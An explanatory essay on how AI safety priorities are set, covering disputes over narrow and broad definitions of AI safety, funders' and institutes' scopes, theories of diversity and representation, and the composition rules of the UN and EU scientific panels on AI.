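# Who sets AI safety priorities: panel composition rules, demographic disclosure and the evidence on broader participation

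## What it means to set AI safety priorities, and who does it

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Its practitioners test chatbots for dangerous knowledge, study how models work internally, and draft rules for the companies that build them. Priority setting means choosing which risks or research questions get attention, money or tests ahead of others, and it is necessary because the field doesn't have enough money or staff to study every possible harm. Safety bodies are the organisations that make these choices, including government institutes, expert panels, laboratory teams, funders and nonprofits.

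Critics say the people in these bodies are too alike. Some want rules that reserve seats for people from poorer countries, from disciplines outside computer science, or with lived experience (knowledge gained by suffering a harm or living under a system rather than studying it). Others want safety organisations to publish figures on who works for them. Much of the case for both proposals rests on the empirical assumption that different people would prioritise different risks.

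### Narrow and broad definitions

In its narrow sense, AI safety concerns three dangers from very capable systems. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Misuse occurs when a person uses a system to cause harm, such as by planning a cyberattack or designing a biological weapon. Loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct or stop a system. The broad sense adds discrimination (such as lending software that marks down applicants from certain postcodes), harm to workers, false information and intrusions on privacy. The narrow sense covers present as well as future harms, since criminals already use AI for fraud, which counts as misuse.

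In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) name the two senses. On the "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. On the "Catastrophic Conception", the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. They argue that many researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked, yet work and speak as though the narrow one were true. Even the broad definition leaves out who may legitimately hold power over AI systems and what justice requires for people whom those systems have wronged, because these questions are not primarily about reducing harm.

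Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the boundary because it affects who reads whom, who counts as an expert and whom politicians invite. They favour the broad definition because they think projects would then compete on their merits. This argument has force only if some neglected line of work would reduce harm and the narrow definition is what keeps it neglected. *AI Safety for Everyone (2025)*, a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research, warns that tying safety to human extinction may put off researchers who approach the field from another angle, and may turn people who doubt the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general.

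The case for the narrow definition is mostly about focus. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction from AI. Yudkowsky wants separate names for preventing extinction and making bank loans fair because they are different problems. Albergotti agrees, and compares a broad AI safety agency to a workplace safety inspectorate that must also fight discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. Albergotti argues that no agency has the capacity for all that, and that the politically divisive tasks would endanger the others. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, replied that safety work at universities and technology companies had always been broad, and that the British government was trying to narrow it. Nelson may well be right about the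 work, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who also prefer a broad definition, concede that the term "AI safety" has been used to refer to catastrophic risks for as long as it has existed.

To some extent, these people disagree because they use "AI safety" to mean different things. A government could give two problems two names and still fund each on its merits. But the definition matters because budgets and invitations are given out under the name "AI safety". Whoever sets the scope of an institute or a grant call has therefore ranked the risks before any expert scores a proposal.

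Britain has set that scope twice. When it founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave it a remit running from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department were handling, and that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He gave no budget for either the institute or the other programmes. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected in the Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change,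 and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its focus had been on security from the start. If so, the staff had already chosen that focus before the government changed the remit.

### Where the choices happen

Funders help set priorities by publishing calls for proposals, which researchers shape their projects to fit. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for technical safety research from the foundation now named Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas. It marked the funder's favourites with a star and those that would face a high bar with a dagger. A more recent call, from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, closed in May 2026. The first of its three aims was to characterise and forecast misalignment.

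The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute runs with governments, charities and AI companies, shows that the decisive choice can be made before anyone applies. The scope in the institute's *Our priority research areas* admits only work on "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". Applicants could choose how to address those risks but could not propose work on a different problem. The field was broad by most standards, with more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff cut these to 101, which expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed, and 60 won grants, including projects in economics, mathematics and cognitive science. Total funding reached £27 million, of which OpenAI supplied £5.6 million.

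AI companies set their priorities in safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will manage risks as their models grow more capable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. These frameworks commonly include "if-then" commitments, under which a company adds safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Choosing the thresholds sets the priorities under these commitments, because a harm without a threshold does not trigger any safeguards.

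Government institutes set safety priorities by choosing what to test. The UK institute tests whether models can help users develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In 2025 it added a team on criminal misuse, whose early concerns included AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

The *International AI Safety Report* is the best-known assessment of the evidence by an international panel. It grew out of the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advise its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United Nations and the European Union have their own scientific panels. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio writes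 that the change followed extensive consultation and lets the report complement the UN panel's work. The 2026 edition still has chapters on jobs and human autonomy, so its scope is somewhat broader than the narrow definition of AI safety.

Researchers also write agendas together and offer them to the field as common ground. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues including Kirk-Giannini, collects fifteen proposals from conversations in 2023 between people from the "AI ethics" and "AI safety" traditions. Most of these conversations took place at a workshop in Berkeley. Curtis and colleagues say they left out proposals that had minimal support among participants, that nobody was available to discuss in depth, or that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions. The selection therefore depended partly on who attended and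 who had time to discuss the proposals.

### Seats, consultation and disclosure

Reformers ask for composition rules, consultation and demographic disclosure, and a safety body could adopt any one of these without the others. A composition rule is a written requirement about who may or must sit on a panel. It may set a quota, which is a minimum number of seats for a group, or a cap, which is a maximum. Consultation asks outsiders for their views through surveys, hearings or workshops, without changing the panel's membership. Demographic disclosure is the publication of aggregate data on the gender, ethnicity, nationality, disability or similar traits of an organisation's people. It gives outsiders evidence they can use to challenge the organisation, but it doesn't itself change who sits on a panel.

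Composition rules and disclosure both concern what political scientists call descriptive representation, in which members share characteristics, such as nationality or gender, with the people they represent. Substantive representation means advancing those people's interests, whether or not the member shares their characteristics. A member can provide one without the other. Suppose a panel wants to represent the content moderators in Nairobi who screen traumatic material for AI companies. A Kenyan engineer who cares only about humans losing control of AI would represent them descriptively, while a labour lawyer from Oslo who pressed for research on their working conditions would represent them substantively. Quotas can directly secure descriptive representation, but they help with substantive representation only to the extent that people who share a background also share concerns.

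The standard account of how much influence a seat on a panel carries comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) drew on experience as a federal adviser on citizen participation in programmes for poor neighbourhoods. She sorted participation schemes into eight rungs by how much power residents had over the result.

| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What residents get |
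|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Places on rubber-stamp committees |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Treatment for their supposed failings |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Information, usually with no channel for reply |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A hearing, with no assurance that it will count |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Some seats or advice, while officials keep the decision |
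| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Power to negotiate and trade with officials |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | A majority of the decision-making seats |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Full managerial power |

The important dividing line on Arnstein's ladder of participation is between placation and partnership. Below that line, officials may listen, but they decide whether there is any uptake, meaning the adoption of participants' input by whoever controls the agenda, the rules or the money. Arnstein observed that a few hand-picked poor residents on a board are easy to outvote if the residents answer to no constituency of their own and the old elite keeps the majority. By this measure, the national nominees who advise on the *International AI Safety Report* are near the middle of the ladder. They give technical feedback, but the writing team incorporates it "where appropriate"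 and has full discretion over the content.

Consultation can also mislead the people who run it. Repeated surveys found that mothers in poor districts most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein wrote that most of them had answered without knowing what else was possible, and might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option. Asking the public to rank a ready-made list of AI risks raises the same problem. Still, consultation sometimes works. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who bought from overpriced local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shops gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions in the neighbourhood instead.

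Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and warned that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. It fits AI less well than it fits a neighbourhood, because a neighbourhood's residents can elect a spokesman, while the people AI may harm live everywhere and have no obvious way to choose one. The ladder also ranks schemes only by how much power they give participants, so a scheme on a high rung won't necessarily set better priorities.

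### How the demand arose

Calls for broader participation first concerned who builds AI, and only later who judges its risks. In April 2019, a few months after 20,000 Google employees walked out over sexual harassment and inequity, the AI Now Institute at New York University published *Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), a review of the literature on gender, race and power in the industry. It described the small numbers of women and Black employees at the large firms and the failures of those firms' products, such as image software that mislabelled Black faces, as "versions of the same problem". The review recommended that companies publish pay by race and gender and put more women and people of colour in senior posts, that universities make conference committees more diverse, and that research on bias draw on more disciplines. Most of the later proposals for safety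 bodies resemble these recommendations, though the review was not aimed at such bodies.

In July 2023, as governments were taking up AI safety, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson published an editorial in *Science* titled "AI Safety on Whose Terms?". According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not settle how to hold AI companies accountable or how to govern the technology. They called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the institutions, incentives and people around it and weighs the values of diverse stakeholders. This is primarily a demand about disciplines and methods, so a panel made up entirely of machine-learning engineers would not meet it, even if the panel satisfied gender and geographic quotas.

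The Bletchley summit made the question a public dispute. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main British and American trade union federations, sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. According to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), the signatories complained that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities "most affected by AI", and that the agenda focused on remote existential risks while people were losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. They wanted those communities to have a "powerful say and equal seat at the table", which means at least partnership on Arnstein's ladder.

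Matt Clifford addressed the second complaint when he told a committee of the UK Parliament that the summit had held sessions on bias, discrimination and misinformation, all of which the organisers regarded as "dimensions of safety". This does not address the first complaint, which was about who attended. The AI Fringe (2023), a series of events around the country that same week, offered a platform to "historically underrepresented" communities, but this fell short of including them in the summit itself.

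Two weeks later, a workshop at Stanford brought together safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* reports that Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, argued there that its shared outlook had made it enviably good at building a field and spreading its ideas, but also risked shutting out outside voices.

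By 2026 the complaint had become political. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, who argues that the movement should put the people AI already hurts at its centre because they will fight hardest. The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a movement built on everyone's grievances would eventually drop existential risk, and that a poorly run one would squander the field's credibility as experts. McCoy and Leicht disagree about whether to let more people in, but both expect newcomers to bring their own priorities. Akshyae Singh, who trains content creators to explain AI safety, complains in the same article that people in the field seldom act without "absolute concrete proof" that something will work.

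## Why a panel's membership might change its priorities

For newcomers to change a single panel's priorities, as McCoy and Leicht expect them to change the field's, four things must happen.

1. The new members hold different views, so they would rank the risks differently from the existing members.
2. The other members hear them.
3. Their views count under the decision rule, which is the procedure that turns members' opinions into a ranking.
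4. The people who control the agenda, the rules or the money take up the result.

If any step fails, the priorities stay the same, so modest doubts about each step add up. If each of the four steps had a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole chain would succeed only about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The 70% is illustrative, but researchers can study each step separately. For example, they can use a survey to test whether two groups rank risks differently, and check a funder's accounts to see whether it acted on advice.

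A panel member from a particular group may not try to represent that group. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge's *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999) describes research on New Hampshire, which in the early 1970s had more women in its legislature than any other American state. Most of these women did not see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year and there was little competition for seats, so it drew many older homemakers with little desire for a political career.

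Even if every step succeeds, the priorities will have changed but may not have improved. *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the 2025 proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, gives two reasons for broader participation. The epistemic reason is that knowledge about AI's harms is scattered among many people, so a panel that draws on more of them will judge better. The fairness reason is that people should have a say in what affects them, whether or not this improves the result.

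### Do diverse groups judge better?

The simplest epistemic argument uses the diversity prediction theorem, which Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, summarises as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". Let θ be the true value of some quantity, sᵢ the estimate of member i, n the number of members and c the mean of their estimates. Then:

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)²

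In words, the squared error of the group's mean equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates, which is what Page means by "diversity" here. The theorem follows from writing each member's error as (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ), squaring it and averaging across members. The cross-terms cancel because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

Suppose three panel members estimate how many thousand people will lose money to voice-cloning fraud next year. They guess 4, 8 and 15, and the true value is 10. The mean guess is 9, so the group's squared error is 1. The members' own squared errors are 36, 4 and 25, which average 21.67. Their squared distances from the mean are 25, 1 and 36, which average 20.67. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the group's squared error of 1, as the theorem states. This is smaller than the best member's squared error of 4.

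*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) shows that greater diversity guarantees greater accuracy only when the groups being compared have the same average distance from the truth, and that adding diversity often increases this distance. The table shows what happens when a fourth member joins the fraud panel.

| Fourth member's guess | Average squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
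|---|---|---|---|
| No fourth member | 21.67 | 20.67 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 18.50 | 16.25 | 2.25 |
| 16 | 25.25 | 24.69 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 116.25 | 98.19 | 18.06 |

A dissenter who guesses 30 makes the panel almost five times as diverse but much less accurate. A newcomer who guesses 16 makes the panel more accurate, while one who guesses 7 makes it less accurate, even though 7 is closer to the truth. The panel was already guessing too low, and 16 offsets that error because it is too high. This is a reason to recruit people whose mistakes differ from those of the existing members, although a panel seldom knows in which direction it is wrong.

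The theorem also requires a true value. The number of fraud victims next year has a true value, even if nobody knows it yet, but there may be no true answer to whether preventing fraud matters more than guarding against a small chance of a pandemic. Without a true value, there is no error for diversity to reduce. If one member cares only about fraud and another only about pandemics, the average of their scores is a compromise. It may be fair, but the theorem gives no reason to call it more accurate than either score. Priority setting involves both kinds of question, and the theorem helps only with the factual ones, such as how likely a harm is and how many people it would hurt.

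Panels also solve problems together, and advocates of diversity often cite a simulation of group problem solving by Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The solvers were simple algorithms that searched for high values on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver's rule was a set of three numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) checked the point one step ahead, then four, then eleven. It moved whenever it found a higher value and stopped when all three checks failed. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when no solver could improve on the result.

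In Hong and Page's simulation, the ten solvers with the best individual scores reached 92.56 as a group, averaged over 50 trials, while ten solvers chosen at random reached 94.53. The best solvers had similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. Hong and Page concluded that "diversity trumps ability", but their solvers hardly differed in ability. In the run the paper describes in detail, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3, so choosing at random gave up little individual ability. A virologist and a randomly chosen citizen differ far more in their ability to judge whether a chatbot's instructions would produce a working pathogen.

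Hong and Page also proved a theorem meant to explain the simulation. They assumed that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that for any solution short of the best, at least one solver can improve it, and that one solver is the best overall. Under these assumptions, for some group and pool sizes, a randomly drawn group outperforms an equally large group of the best individuals from a bigger random pool.

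The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that this theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because it omits a necessary assumption, that no two solutions have the same value. To show that the corrected version is trivial, Thompson imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls almost certainly produce a group that includes all six solvers, who by assumption always find the best solution together. The fifty best solvers from 10,000 rolls are almost certainly all copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails, so the random group does better. Employers don't choose from a pool with many copies of each applicant, so Thompson concludes that the theorem offers no guidance on hiring.

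Thompson also reran the simulation with groups built to be as diverse as possible. They did worse than the median random group, when they should have done better if diversity explained the random groups' success. Thompson therefore credits randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms. She adds that Hong and Page's diversity score only counts disagreements between lists of numbers, so it could equally well be called a hostility score and the simulation taken as proof that panels should recruit people who dislike each other.

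Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though he sees value in her point about randomness. Singer, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends diversity as the explanation and argues that the dispute shows a need for clearer measures of it. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski replicated the models and found that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. That seems the right conclusion for anyone designing a panel. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, cite Hong and Page among their evidence that AI research should pursue many goals at once, but the citation gives little support. Their practical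 cases support the argument better, such as tools for predicting crime or job performance that developers sell without knowing enough about the field.

Hong and Page wrote about functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent problems and search for solutions. They think nationality, gender or age plausibly influences both. They also warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict, worse communication and less trust, any of which could stop a new member from being heard.

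### How the panel counts opinions

New members who hold a different view and are listened to may still not change the ranking, depending on how the panel combines scores. Suppose a panel of 40 scores topics from 1 to 10. Eight new members give the working conditions of data labellers a 9, and the other 32 members give it a 3. The mean is 4.2, but the median is 3, as it would be if the eight had also given it a 3. If all 40 members give election forgeries a 4, data labellers' working conditions rank above forgeries by the mean but below them by the median. The eight would have to persuade twelve colleagues to raise their scores before the median changed.

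The median still has the advantage of protecting a panel against members who exaggerate. Under the mean, the eight could raise their topic's score to 4.4 by giving it a 10. A panel could also let each member nominate one topic for study, which would guarantee the minority's topic a place on the agenda whatever its average score. Requiring consensus would have the opposite effect, because any one member could block a topic. Reformers who negotiate over seats but ignore the scoring rule may therefore gain seats without changing the panel's priorities.

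The number of members from each group matters less when members can persuade each other. Mansbridge distinguishes aggregation, in which a body settles conflicts of interest by counting votes, from deliberation, in which it tries to understand the problem. Aggregation requires members in proportion to the size of each group, but in deliberation one person who supplies the missing fact should in theory be enough.

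This distinction also helps answer a common complaint about composition rules, that nobody can say which groups deserve seats. Two critics of American health boards asked in 1981 whether left-handers and redheads should have seats. Mansbridge replies that left-handers should be included when their perspective is relevant to the decision, as it is in the design of surgical instruments. By the same reasoning, people whom facial recognition has misidentified have a better claim to help plan tests of police software than tests of whether models can design toxins.

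Mansbridge thinks a lone representative is seldom enough in practice. People in a small minority may not dare to voice an unpopular position, and colleagues may dismiss it as a personal quirk. One person can't sit on every subcommittee, where much of the work happens, or convey the disagreements within a group. Several members can also develop ideas among themselves before taking them to a sceptical majority.

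### The right to a say

The fairness argument, which doesn't depend on better forecasts, usually starts from the all-affected principle that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion available but worried about where it led. Dahl quoted a Latin American friend who said, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in US elections. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts this sort of conclusion and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

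Ibrahim Habli, who directs a doctoral training centre in safe AI at the University of York, makes a similar demand in engineering terms in *Why safe AI needs diversity*. Engineers ask whether a system is "acceptably safe", and Habli responds by asking "acceptable to whom, and under what circumstances?" A panel cannot determine by measurement how much risk patients should bear for a faster diagnosis, so there is a good case for asking the patients.

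Taken literally, the all-affected principle would give billions of people a vote on a safety institute's testing plan. Fung and Gray describe more modest versions. Affected people can have a right to speak, or decision-makers can have a duty to review how their choices affect outsiders. Under another version, a decision that harms people who had no influence over it is a reason to investigate. These versions suit safety bodies better than a worldwide vote.

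Another version gives people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. This seems fair but is hard to apply to priority setting, because the panel would need to know which risks are most serious before it could decide who should rank them. If the main danger from AI is human extinction, almost everyone has a similar stake, but if it is biased lending, borrowers in certain postcodes have a much larger stake than other people. A safety body can partly avoid this problem by setting the scope first and then asking whom the risks within it affect, but whoever chose the scope before would still choose it.

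The main objection to giving seats to the people AI affects is that it dilutes expertise. Seats are limited, and as the fraud example showed, an inaccurate member can make a panel's estimates worse. Part of the answer is that experts in one question aren't necessarily experts in another. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates the technical problem of building constraints into an AI system from the normative problem of deciding what the constraints should be. Training in machine learning is essential for the technical problem but gives no special authority on the normative one. Some would give that authority to moral philosophers, and others to the public.

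Mansbridge's second answer concerns how members get their seats. She grants that filling a national legislature by lottery would probably reduce its skill considerably. If the legislature instead reserves some seats for a group and chooses able people from it, the loss depends on why the group holds so few seats now. She expects almost no loss of talent if the reason has nothing to do with ability and the group is large.

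For AI panels, this reply works better for some composition rules than for others. If a panel on biological weapons lacks Kenyan biosecurity specialists because nobody invited them, a geographic quota barely lowers its expertise. But if a country has only a handful of people trained in evaluating advanced models, reserving a seat for each country could lower a panel's expertise substantially. A seat for lived experience replaces the usual qualification, so it makes sense only where that experience is useful knowledge.

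### Knowledge from the receiving end

Standpoint theory tries to explain when such experience is useful. Wylie and Sismondo (2015), in *Standpoint Theory, in Science*, describe its central claim as an "inversion": marginalised people, whom others often discount as sources of knowledge, may be better placed to understand social relations. For example, a worker who gets shifts from an algorithm may know that it penalises people for taking sick leave, while the engineers who built it see only that productivity has risen.

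Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, explains that standpoint theorists reject the view that oppressed people are automatically right, which cannot account for marginalised people who sincerely accept the ideas that justify their own oppression. Critics often mistake this view for the theory itself. The theory's weaker claim is plausible, but it is limited to what people in a given position can observe. Someone who loses a job to software learns a lot about automation but very little about whether a future model will deceive its developers.

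A seat based on group experience can also make its holder a spokesperson for the whole group. Mansbridge considers this tendency, called essentialism, the most serious drawback of reserving seats. Applied to women, it implies that they all share some essential quality and that men cannot represent them. It can also hide conflicts within a group. When an Illinois commission on women's status debated a bill that would have made accused rapists prove consent, only one of its 16 members was a Black woman. Black women had particular reasons for unease about the bill, including the history of lynching and the different rates at which courts convicted Black and white men. Mansbridge could not tell how much, if at all, the commission had discussed these concerns.

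She proposes justifying a group's seats by its history and present circumstances, not by its nature, and filling them with people who disagree with each other. A panel with three members from Africa who disagree about open-source models is less likely to treat any one of them as speaking for the whole continent. This is a good answer, but it requires several seats for each group, which a small panel can't offer to many groups.

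The philosopher Olúfémi Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, describes another problem, which adding seats would not solve. A freelance journalist once offered him a story because he is Black and she is not, although neither had lived in the kind of poor neighbourhood it concerned. Táíwò's parents had entered the United States under rules that favoured skilled workers, and this advantage helped him get into advanced classes and then university. He writes that if he had grown up in such a neighbourhood, he and the journalist would probably never have spoken. People who reach influential rooms tend to get there because of the ways they differ from the people they are supposed to represent. This may apply to the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose members come from many countries but have similar educational backgrounds.

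Táíwò grants that such people may well know more than the others in the room, and that listening to them is often an improvement. But he would rather build new rooms, and his example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. An official who, like many residents, was African American oversaw the city's switch to a polluted river, so shared identity did not protect them. A month later, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad. The state's environmental department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that it was safe. Residents then worked with outside scientists, handed out sampling kits and proved the department wrong. Táíwò credits their long campaign with pushing the state towards a $600 million settlement.

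The Flint water crisis supports both standpoint theory and its critics. Residents noticed the problem before officials admitted it, but they needed laboratories to prove that the water contained lead. A safety body could likewise pay for independent tests of systems people have complained about, without changing its membership.

### When shared characteristics are worth the cost

Mansbridge's title asks whether Black people should represent Black people and women should represent women, and her answer is "a contingent yes". She thinks descriptive representation is worth some drawbacks in four circumstances. In the first two it improves substantive representation, and in the other two it brings separate benefits.

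- **Mistrust.** People from a group that others have long dominated may speak more openly to one of their own.
- **Uncrystallised interests.** An issue is so new that parties and candidates have not taken positions on it, so voters can't choose a representative by policy.
- **A history of exclusion.** Seeing members of a group in office weakens the belief that they are unfit to govern.
- **Low legitimacy.** People who see their group represented may feel that they were present when the decision was made.

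Mansbridge illustrates uncrystallised interests with the example of Carol Moseley-Braun, who in 1993 was the only Black member of the US Senate. Another senator had tried to renew a design patent for an emblem featuring the Confederate flag through an amendment to an unrelated bill. Moseley-Braun noticed the amendment, objected, and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes that it was defeated. She had only one vote in a hundred, so her influence came from seeing a problem that others had missed and making them care about it.

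Many AI harms are uncrystallised in this sense. Few voters had a view on AI companions for teenagers before the products existed, so a panel would have had no settled opinion to consult. A panel member whose child has used one might notice a danger that a specialist in cyberattacks would overlook. The argument is weaker for risks that a panel already understands well, because any competent member can raise those.

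Mansbridge warned in 1999 that permanent quotas are rigid and encourage essentialism, and preferred measures that are easy to change, such as party targets and training for candidates. *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* (2023) is far more favourable to some quotas, at least outside the United States. She cites Anna Catalano Weeks's finding that gender quotas had some of their largest effects on uncrystallised issues such as parental leave. Party leaders tend to avoid these issues because they divide their own members. Where governments have reserved seats at random, researchers can test such effects more rigorously. Mansbridge also conceded that she had not stressed enough how institutions limit what representatives can achieve.

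Her argument needs some adjustment for AI panels because the representatives she describes are mostly elected. Voters judge whether a candidate shares their experience and can later vote that person out. Ministers, companies or international officials usually appoint the members of a safety panel. If they fill a group's quota with someone who shares none of its concerns, the group cannot vote that person out.

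## Rules on who sits on AI safety panels today

Written composition rules are the main limit on whom ministers and international officials can appoint to a safety panel. The two most detailed sets of rules govern the scientific panels of the United Nations and the European Union. The UN General Assembly set the UN panel's rules in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The European Commission set the EU panel's rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which fills in details of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

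The table compares these with four looser rules, which cover the AI Act's Advisory Forum, the national nominees who advise on the *International AI Safety Report*, committees that advise the US government, and teams that follow the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Body | What the rule counts | Does it bind? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Nationality and affiliation (at most two members each); one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country; gender and geographical balance | Yes, but "balance" has no figure | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly votes on it |
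| EU scientific panel | Nationality (one to three members per European country, and at least four-fifths European overall); gender, when two candidates are equally qualified | Yes, with exceptions | The European Commission, which also picks the members |
| EU Advisory Forum | Type of organisation | Yes, but without figures | The European Commission, which also picks the members |
| Advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* | One nominee per invited government or organisation | As a working practice, not a law | Each government, for its own nominee |
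| US federal advisory committees | Points of view and functions | Yes, but without figures | The agency that forms the committee; courts disagree about their own role |
| Teams using NIST's framework | Demographics, disciplines, experience and background | No | Each organisation, for itself |

Most of the numerical requirements in these rules concern nationality. Anyone with a list of members can check whether a panel meets a numerical requirement, but where a rule requires only something like "balance", the appointing body decides for itself whether it has complied.

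### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They report each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The resolution that created the panel also requires the Secretary-General to weigh expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance, but sets no minimum for any of them.

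The numerical rules alone guarantee very little balance. With 40 seats and at most two members per nationality, the panel needs at least 20 nationalities, so 19 rich countries and one poor one could fill it without breaking any of these rules. The actual panel has 37 nationalities, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. UN officials went well beyond the numerical requirements, but a future Secretary-General with a different idea of balance would not have to.

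The wording is vague partly because governments disagreed about who should control nominations. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the talks in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Iran said selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States" (Rahimi-Midani, 2025, *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*). The final text provides for an open call, with "due consideration" for governments' nominees.

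Affected communities had little chance to ask for their own seats. Rahimi-Midani writes that in eight months of negotiations, governments invited them, along with academics, companies and civil society groups, to only two sessions of a couple of hours each. Rahimi-Midani also warns that the cap could shut out good candidates who have two nationalities or several employers. The resolution does not explain how to count such people.

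The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *FAQ* lists more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, so about one applicant in 65 won a seat. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, the cultural agency UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. The Secretary-General then proposed 19 women and 21 men. At their first meeting, the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines.

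The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus in August 2025, but when the list of panel members came before it in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

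The American representative called the panel and its companion forum for governments a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reported that she also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. These objections have little to do with the panel's composition, but she also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. That complaint has some merit, because the published criteria and the number of applicants don't explain why one qualified person got a seat and another did not.

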